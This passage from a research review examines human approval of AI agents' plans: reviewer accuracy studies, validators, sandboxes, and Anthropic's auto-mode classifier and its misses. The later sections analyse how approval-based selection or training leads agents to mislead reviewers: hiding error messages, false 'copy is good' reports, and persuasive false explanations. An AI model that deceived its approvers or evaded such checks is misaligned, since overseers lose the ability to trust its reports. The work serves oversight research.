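This is weaker support for plan approval than it seems. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "the best possible", so a participant who believed the explanation without checking it would have scored as well as one who checked. Chakraborti and colleagues threatened a large penalty for accepting a route that couldn't work, but never showed participants such a route. The study therefore measured whether explanations help people recognise good plans, but an approver also has to recognise bad ones.

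The participants also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. Model reconciliation assumes that the approver can find the best plan in her own model as well as the software can. These people had all the facts they needed for a simple route and still weren't sure. With a 30-step plan, an approver could learn every relevant fact and still not see why the plan follows from them.

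Which facts an explanation includes also matters. Several explanations may tie for the smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which people valued some of these more than others, although they were equivalent in theory.

### Choosing the plan she expects

A planner can avoid having to explain a plan by choosing one that the approver already expects. Researchers call this an explicable plan. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the planner minimise

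$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^A)$$

where $\pi^A$ is the plan the person expects and "dist" measures how far the two plans differ. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost is worth paying for a familiar plan. At zero, the planner ignores her expectations.

In one test, a robot built towers from blocks that looked alike, but some were heavy and took more effort to lift. The plan that took the least effort to build a tower of three was to leave a heavy block in place and stack two light ones on top. People who couldn't tell which block was heavy expected the robot to move fewer blocks. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan and rated how comprehensible they were out of 10. The expected plans averaged 9.65 and the least-effort plans 6.92. In a simulation of a rover, plans that an observer could predict more easily were slightly longer, averaging 24.6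 steps instead of 23.1.

That is a small loss, but the loss can be much larger. In the search-and-rescue study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. The routes that people expected needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. Routes in between needed one correction and had an average cost of 8.5. These averages come from partly different maps, so the comparison is rough. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats the two methods as a trade-off, in which a planner can choose a slightly worse plan that needs less explanation. No such compromise is possible if the owner of the archive expects an uncompressed copy, because the folder fits on the disk only when compressed.

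The plan people expect is sometimes the better one. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices in an office. The robot's most efficient plan was to carry a drink and a device on the same tray. In the paper's model of what people expect, this was risky because the cup might tip over, so the more explicable plan took them separately. Nine people rated the separate trips as easier to understand, though they were less efficient by the robot's measure. But that measure left out the damage a spill could do to a device, so the separate trips may have corrected the planner's mistake rather than sacrificed efficiency for the observer's sake.

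When a plan surprises the person approving it, either she or the planner may be missing a fact. For approval to work as oversight, the planner shouldn't assume that she only needs reassurance. If it always gave her the plan she expected, she wouldn't be surprised in either case, and they would not have the conversation that could show which of them was missing something.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

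Suppose an agent is tidying two disks that each hold a copy of an archive. It asks to delete the copy on the old disk, and the owner agrees because there is another copy on the new disk. A week later it asks to clear the new disk, and she agrees because she remembers the copy on the old one. Either approval would have been sensible by itself, but together they leave her with no copy of the archive.

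Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure. A failure is local if the pending action alone reveals it, as with a payment to a forbidden recipient. An approver who reads the whole plan in advance might catch a cumulative failure, especially if the plan states how many copies will remain after each step. If the harm comes from a departure from the plan during execution, as when an agent put raw invoice rows into an auditor's report, the approver needs to know what has already happened.

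A complete log contains this information, but the reader has to piece it together. The fourth screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues pieced some of it together for the reviewer. It contained the same facts as the screen with the user's restriction and the full log, but it added a statement above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The statement didn't indicate whether this broke the rules. The screen also highlighted the relevant log entries, which the reviewer could open.

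Each screen had 20 of the 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
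| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The benefit of also stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, stating it lowered approvals of forbidden requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The statement also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen. Readers most need help with these cases, and one sentence may be too short for them.

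The slight fall in approvals of harmless requests could matter more outside the experiment, where fewer than half of requests are bad. For example, the planner described earlier produces good plans 98% of the time, with a good plan worth 10 and a bad one −20. Reviewers as accurate as those on the first screen would lower the average value of its plans by about 0.6, and reviewers as accurate as those on the fourth would lower it by about 1.1. The second loss is larger because the extra mistaken vetoes outweigh the extra bad plans caught. Reviewers who seldom saw a bad plan might well veto fewer good ones, but they might also catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

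### Quicker checking, misplaced confidence

Arranging evidence well can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that drafts a plan for its user to edit, in three studies of 12 people each. The second and third studies concerned finished work but tested displays that could also present a plan.

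In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those users noticed. The plan to look up the prices and compare them was sound, but the agent made an error in carrying out one step.

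The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People shown a flowchart of its steps, the display most like a plan, identified only 39% of wrong answers. They identified 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gaps may partly reflect their difficulty. But the reasons people gave also suggest that the display mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. An approver may likewise accept a plan because its steps look sensible, even though its faults lie in details that the list of steps leaves out.

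In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a display that combined the checklist and the full record with the ordinary display. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the combined display and 271 with the ordinary one. They judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. When they missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the combined display, up from 3.6. These figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants, but a display is a poor safeguard if it doesn't help people catch more errors and makes them more confident when they miss one.

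In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when the screen stated the combined effect. This may be because those statements came from a separate record of what the agent had done and were always correct. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met. Hossain and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice an incorrect statement.

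Both results support showing an approver the agent's assumptions as well as its planned steps. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the list of assumptions and used it to find errors. For the archive, such a list might read "Nobody still needs the originals. The backup is running." The owner could check both in a few minutes, but seeing only the four steps would not prompt them to do so.

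### What software can check for her

Software can do much of the checking that people do badly. A plan validator is a program that checks step by step whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the plan reaches its goal. VAL, a validator that Chakraborti and colleagues used in their experiments, does this for plans in PDDL. A validator checks the late steps of a long plan as reliably as the early ones, and similar software can follow all 1,024 paths through a plan with ten conditions.

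The software can also test rules that apply throughout a plan. For the archive, the owner could require that the originals or a checked copy exist at every moment. The software would reject any plan that deletes the originals before the check, even if the description of the deletion lacks the right precondition. It would also reject the plan that clears both disks. The owner would have to think of the rule herself, but she could judge that one rule instead of 435 pairs of steps.

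A validator can't check whether the description matches the world, for instance whether the new disk still has 300 gigabytes free. A valid plan also isn't necessarily a good one. The plans with and without compression are both valid in the owner's original model, so a validator wouldn't help her choose between them.

Running an agent's commands on a protected copy of the files can reveal effects that no one has described. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Instead of guessing what a command such as "python3 setup.py" will do, the user can see which files it created, changed or deleted. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to serve its goal, but they hadn't touched the real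 files, so the user could still reject them.

With YoloFS, people approve a plan's results instead of the plan itself, which is possible only when the results can be held back until someone approves them. Nobody can undo sending an email or letting an agent read a password, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before it allows access to sensitive files. A long list of changed files can also be as hard to review as a long plan.

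Other checks compare what an agent is about to do with what the user has forbidden. The program behind the fourth screen of Hossain and colleagues records which files each new file came from, so a report built from invoice rows stays linked to them. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the program could block actions, one small model carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. Without the user's own restriction, the program detected only 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. It also detected fewer when the attacks were designed to evade it (60 of 80).

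All these tools need someone to say what the work is for. In 76 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Suppose a planner reduces the owner's request to "clear the old disk" and lists the existence of the originals as the only condition for deleting them. Its best plan would then be a single step, deleting the originals. A validator would pass this plan, and a simulation would show an empty disk, which matches the planner's goal. The owner could see what was wrong without technical knowledge if she read the plan before accepting it.

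## Do reviewers catch bad plans?

Several experiments have tested how often people catch faults they are able to see. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots in the 1990s.

### A route between two thunderstorms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 professional pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Three groups of ten each used a different version of a planning program. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program filled in the fuel, times and altitudes. The constraints version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version could do all of this and also displayed its own route as soon as the problem appeared.

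For one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, that route was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A route to the west was clearly better. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and one with the sketching version.

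With only ten pilots in each group, a gap between one and four could easily arise by chance. An earlier problem in the same experiment showed a clearer difference, although every route the pilots chose there was acceptable. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 18 chose one that passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, and six stayed further away. The sketchers had to zoom in to draw the stretch where the shorter route turned towards the storm, so they saw how little room it left and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed clear of the weather.

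The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio had compared it with other routes first. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three in the constraints group. Several of the nine produced the western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence on its last third. They then accepted the program's eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain its weather was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Because these pilots did consider an alternative, Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

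Pilots who had to plan for themselves made other mistakes. One sketcher flew around the whole storm system to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. In another problem, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, and three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should instead offer the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might overlook a better route that the program missed.

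*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports results for 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and 30 pilots. When a suggestion appeared while people were still working out the problem, it influenced how they assessed the situation and compared routes. A poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision. An approver who had no part in building a plan is in the same position, because the first thing she sees is the planner's answer.

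Pilots also miss problems when the automation must wait for their agreement. In Olson and Sarter (2001), *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in which the automation's proposed actions could conflict with the intentions of the pilot or the air traffic controller. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Many pilots valued the control that management by consent gave them, but that control is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know what the automation is about to do.

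### Plans from a language model

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles plan approval in current AI agents. In it, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, for six simulated everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, some could supervise the execution step by step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

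Participants who could read the plans but not edit them distrusted, on average, 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their verdicts didn't help distinguish good plans from bad. In the off-switch game, a planner would have a reason not to consult an approver with these rates. For the plan worth +10 or −20, waiting for this approver would be worth about half a point less than acting at once.

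Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. The faulty credit card plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. But a plan for exchanging currency never did, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Although the tutorial had explained this limit, only 11% of the people in one group and 20% in the other distrusted the plan.

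Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Some repaired the currency plan, and its rate of correct outcomes rose from zero to 10–13%. But people also made sound plans worse, so average plan quality fell slightly. In an alarm-setting task where the original plan was correct, the rate of correct outcomes fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

Supervising the execution helped most in a task to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the rate of correct outcomes from 3–6% to 22–23%, so most outcomes were still wrong.

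He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible. Each was neatly structured and covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine". A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its flawed plans would probably look at least as convincing.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It also occurs in tasks much simpler than judging a plan. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compares people's accuracy before and after they saw face recognition software's answer. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45%. These figures are rough because the software made only two errors at each level of time pressure. The experiment also didn't establish that more time pressure made people accept more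 errors.

### One dangerous command among many

The pilots judged four problems in a three-hour session. Someone supervising a coding agent may have to answer dozens of requests in that time, so approval fatigue may add to automation bias. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how well people review such requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

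The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not most of the misses, since about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. If breaks kept reviewers as alert as they were at the start, they would still miss about five dangerous commands in six. Differences between testers could also explain the decline. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along.

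Human review would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how well they review, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users' decisions to skip review are more informative. At some point, 62% of users have either bypassed the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

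### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version of auto mode checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a more careful second pass reviews whatever the first one blocked. After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user how to proceed.

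This version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a safety company that attacked it with invented cases. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

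In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. An approved plan could help because it records what the user has agreed to. But the agent writes the plan, so a classifier that accepted it as evidence of consent would again be relying on the agent's words. The only check on those words would be the approval of a user who may not have read them closely.

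### Weighing the figures

Anthropic published the comparison between testers and auto mode in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. Some of the announcement's supporting evidence is weak. For instance, Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, and a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for important production systems, those sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

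In another test, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. None succeeded against auto mode. But even with all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result.

The main experiment is stronger, since people and software judged the same commands. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. People with years of their own work at risk would probably review commands more carefully. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

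Reviewers did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved or refused every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time, while allowing 94% of the actions that the task required. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many may have welcomed the call, so approving it was not necessarily a failure of attention.

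Yan also tested whether people would be stricter if they had fewer requests to answer. For a second group, a model approved eight of the required actions, leaving ten requests that included all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive requests, no better than the people who answered all 18. But answering all 18 took less than two and a half minutes on average, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter.

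The table sets these results beside those of Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged single requests on screens with different amounts of information.

| Study | What people judged | Bad items they stopped | Good items they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, automatic version | One poor route | 60% | – |
| He and colleagues, people who could not edit | Six plans, three of them flawed | 13% | 13% |
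| Hossain and colleagues | 12 requests, six of them forbidden | 45–76% | 8–14% |
| Yan, people who approved every action | 18 actions, seven of them excessive | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic | One planted command in a long session | 14% | Not reported |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the two lowest rates may have different causes. In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was obvious but appeared only once among many harmless prompts, and people who have seen only harmless prompts have little reason to expect a dangerous one. In the experiment by He and colleagues, half the plans were flawed, but the flaws were hard to see. Serious faults in real plans may well be both rare and hard to see.

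Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it submits, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. People evidently do more than click through plans, understandably, since plans come up much less often and describe the work they care about. But users also reject plans in order to change them, and may turn down a safe plan because they want a different name for a new file. If one plan in ten had a serious fault, users could reject 39% of all plans and still miss every faulty one. Measuring how many faulty plans users catch would require plans whose faults are already known, and Anthropic planted only commands, not plans.

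### What practitioners say about their own reviewing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested whether the result ran.

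In the survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had done the same, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps the testers cared less than people do at work, or people overestimate their own vigilance. The survey respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and may have been unusually interested in the subject.

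Some inattention is sensible. Several interviewees said they relax when the agent runs in a closed-off environment, and one relied on backups and saved versions to recover from mistakes. A person who approves requests unread because she thinks she can undo everything is leaving her review until the work is done, which fails only if some of the effects are permanent.

A refusal can also achieve less than the person intended. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. The agent stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Plan review is a natural time to make that distinction. If a plan depends on reading a file of passwords, the approver can reject the approach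 before the agent starts and state what the next plan must avoid.

### Asking reviewers for their reasons

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work gradually weakens the skills that reviewing requires. The paper builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moments when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. For example, an archive owner who never copies files herself may forget how copying goes wrong. Much of the paper's evidence comes from people using AI to write, make decisions or do medical work, and from developers' accounts of their own experience, so the long-term effect on people who approve agents' plans is still a prediction.

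Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that, unlike a search engine, which returns something to evaluate, an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long task. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They agree that clearer displays can help, but not that they will solve the problem, because people must still read them with the same limited attention and an explanation can itself be wrong.

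They propose several ways to keep reviewers thinking. In "pre-commitment", the reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. In a "reasoning probe", the program questions her at an important moment, for example by asking what assumption her approval rests on. The archive's owner might answer, "There will be a checked copy before the originals go." After writing that, she would be more likely to notice that the plan has the agent delete the originals before checking the copy.

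The flight-planning experiments give some support to pre-commitment, since the pilots who drew their own routes thought harder about the forecast. But those pilots also produced some inefficient routes, and an approver who has to work out her own plan first saves much less time by using an agent. Forming a view first also doesn't always stop people from abandoning it. In the face matching experiment, people made an initial judgment before seeing the software's answer, and many still gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one.

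Reasoning probes take less time, but people could soon answer them as automatically as they click "approve", or have another program write the answers. They are therefore better suited to reviewing one plan than 50 separate actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI, and leave future research to test whether their proposals work for agents.

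They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. An organisation could treat a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors would also help measure what share of bad plans reviewers catch, which Anthropic's figure for rejected plans does not show. Even a few planted plans can separate good reviewers from poor ones. Someone who catches 90% of bad plans has a 59% chance of catching five out of five ($0.9^5$), while someone who catches half has only a 3% chance ($0.5^5$). The planted faults must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches real faults. Something other than the reviewer must also prevent the planted plans from running.

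Regularly planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see bad plans more often. But it makes the review a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge employees. A reviewer who fears a poor score may veto anything unusual, including good plans.

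## What happens when the planner anticipates its approver?

Planted faults measure how many bad plans a reviewer catches when the faults aren't tailored to her. Real plans may reach her through a process that favours whatever she tends to accept, and then the faults she meets will mostly be the ones she misses. The simplest such process is selection, as when a company tries 20 versions of a planner and keeps the one whose plans users approve most often. This selects for approval even if no version contains any information about users. Training on approval goes further, because each accepted plan makes the planner more likely to produce similar plans. A planner may also estimate what its approver knows and will accept, and use that estimate to decide what to do. Only this last planner anticipates her in the ordinary sense, but the plans she sees may look the same in all three cases.

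### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Selection does harm through a statistical effect that needs no bad intent. Let $V$ be a plan's true value, which varies between plans with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The approver sees $A = V + e$, where her error $e$ is independent of the value and has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow normal distributions, a plan that appears to be worth $a$ is really worth, on average,

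$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid A = a] = \frac{a}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, the true value is a tenth of the apparent value. Apparent values then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.16$, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking of 100 plans therefore appears to be worth about 7.9 but is worth about 0.8.

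| Plans to choose from | Best plan appears worth ($\sigma = 3$) | It is worth | Best plan appears worth ($\sigma = 1$) | It is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Searching still helps, since a plan picked at random is worth nothing on average. But the more plans the planner considers, the more the best-looking one's apparent value exceeds its real value. When $\sigma$ is 3, the best-looking of 100 plans is worse than doing nothing about one time in five, compared with about one time in a hundred when $\sigma$ is 1. Reducing the approver's errors from $\sigma = 3$ to $\sigma = 1$ adds more real value than letting the planner consider a hundred times as many plans.

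An approver who knew these figures could divide every apparent value by ten. She would still prefer the same plan, but she could better judge whether to carry it out. If carrying out any plan took work worth 1, then without the correction she would accept the plan that looked worth 7.9 and lose 0.2 on average. With the correction, she would value that plan at 0.79 and decline it.

These results assume that very large errors are extremely rare, and they change when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which half are smaller than 1 in magnitude but a few are enormous. The best-looking of 100 plans then typically appears to be worth about 46, but a plan with that score is really worth about 0.04. A score that high almost always comes from a very large error, so it is almost no evidence of the plan's value. More search now leads to a worse choice. The best-looking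 of five plans is really worth considerably more than the best-looking of 100, and the true value falls towards zero as the number of plans rises further.

Nobody has measured whether the errors people make when approving plans stay within bounds. Misjudging how long a copy will take is a bounded error, but failing to see that a step deletes the only copy of the archive is not. One such oversight can make a disastrous plan look like the quickest and cheapest available.

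### Training on what gets approved

Training repeats this selection many times, and it can spread features that nobody set out to reward. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every possible plan by a weight $w$, which averages 1 and is higher for plans that earn more approval. Let $z$ be 1 if a plan has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of plans with the trait then changes by

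$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Selecting plans by approval is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait spreads if it is correlated with approval, whether or not it causes the approval. Suppose a fifth of a planner's plans come with a reassuring summary, and the approver accepts 60% of those and 50% of the rest. If each round weights plans by their chance of acceptance, the share with a reassuring summary rises to 23% after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty.

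Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the equation for reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They call the spread of an unrewarded trait "hitchhiking". In models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the equation's predictions closely tracked the changes they measured.

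*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar result from an early experiment with human reviewers. People with limited time judged a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems before and after the model was trained on a reward that stood in for human approval. After training, people accepted the model's answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

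A comparison run rewarded the model for being correct instead. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the model's explanations, so reviewers generally found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". Rewarding correctness therefore removed the pressure to persuade, but it also produced good answers that people couldn't recognise as good. Reviewers might mistakenly veto more plans from a planner trained this way. The models are now old, and reviewing answers is easier than reviewing plans, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between the two rewards.

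Part of the trouble is that reviewers see only some of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent trained on ratings from a person who sees a partial record, forms a belief about the rest and rates the result accordingly. In one example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with simpler figures than the original, that the installation works half the time, which is worth 6, and otherwise fails, which is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error message is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. On average, leaving the messages visible is worth 0.5 and hiding them is worth 0.

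The ratings can favour the opposite choice. When the log is empty, the person thinks that a failure lies behind it with probability $p$, and otherwise that the agent didn't try, which is worth 0. She rates an empty log $-6p$, so an agent that hides its failures earns an average rating of

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6p) = 3 - 3p$$

That is higher than 0.5 whenever $p$ is below five sixths, so training on her ratings will teach the agent to hide failures unless she is already very suspicious of empty logs.

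*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that, under certain conditions, such training must produce an agent that makes its results look better than they are, does wasteful extra work to make a good impression, or both. The extra work might be running the check on the archive five times to make the report look thorough. The paper also shows that if the trainer knows what the person could see and allows for it, the person's ratings are sometimes enough to work out what she values. In other realistic cases, the ratings fit several answers, and more ratings of the same kind would not settle which is right.

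### Approval as a subgoal

None of these agents needs a representation of the person, but a planner that has one can reach the same result by reasoning, without being trained on approval. Planning software works backwards from a goal. If an action requires some fact to be true first, making it true becomes a subgoal. Once the deletion requires the owner's approval, getting that approval becomes a subgoal, just like having enough disk space, and the planner looks for actions that achieve it.

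Suppose the planner's description of the archive task includes these actions:

| Action | What must hold before it | What holds after it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the originals | The owner has approved | The old disk is clear | 1 minute |
| Ask for approval | The owner believes there is a good copy | The owner has approved | 1 minute |
| Check the copy and report the result | A copy is on the new disk | The copy has passed the check, and the owner believes there is a good copy | 20 minutes |
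| Report that the copy is good | – | The owner believes there is a good copy | 1 minute |

Two sequences of actions reach the goal. One checks the copy, asks for approval and then deletes, which takes 22 minutes. The other reports that the copy is good without checking it, then asks and deletes, which takes three minutes. Both are valid plans by the definition that planning software uses, so a planner that minimises time chooses the false report. It does so because the problem description lists the owner's belief as a condition to be met, and the false report is a quick way to meet it. The planner has no aim of deceiving the owner and places no value on approval itself.

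MAPGEN could never have produced a plan like this, because none of its actions had a person's belief as an effect. A designer who wants a planner to explain itself has to include such effects. Requiring the copy to pass the check before the last action could fix this plan, but similar rules can't cover everything a language model might say, because no one can list every possible statement and the facts that would make it true. An enforced check on the deletion itself is safer, because the files' survival then doesn't depend on what the owner believes about the copy.

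### Explanations that persuade by being false

Model reconciliation corrects the approver's beliefs until a plan makes sense to her, and every correction must agree with the planner's own model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, examines what happens if a designer drops that requirement. In its search-and-rescue scenario, rubble blocks the direct route, and a teammate with an outdated map asks about the detour. An honest explanation has to mention every heap of rubble, because if it named only one, another short route would still look open on her map. A single false statement might be enough to make the detour make sense to her.

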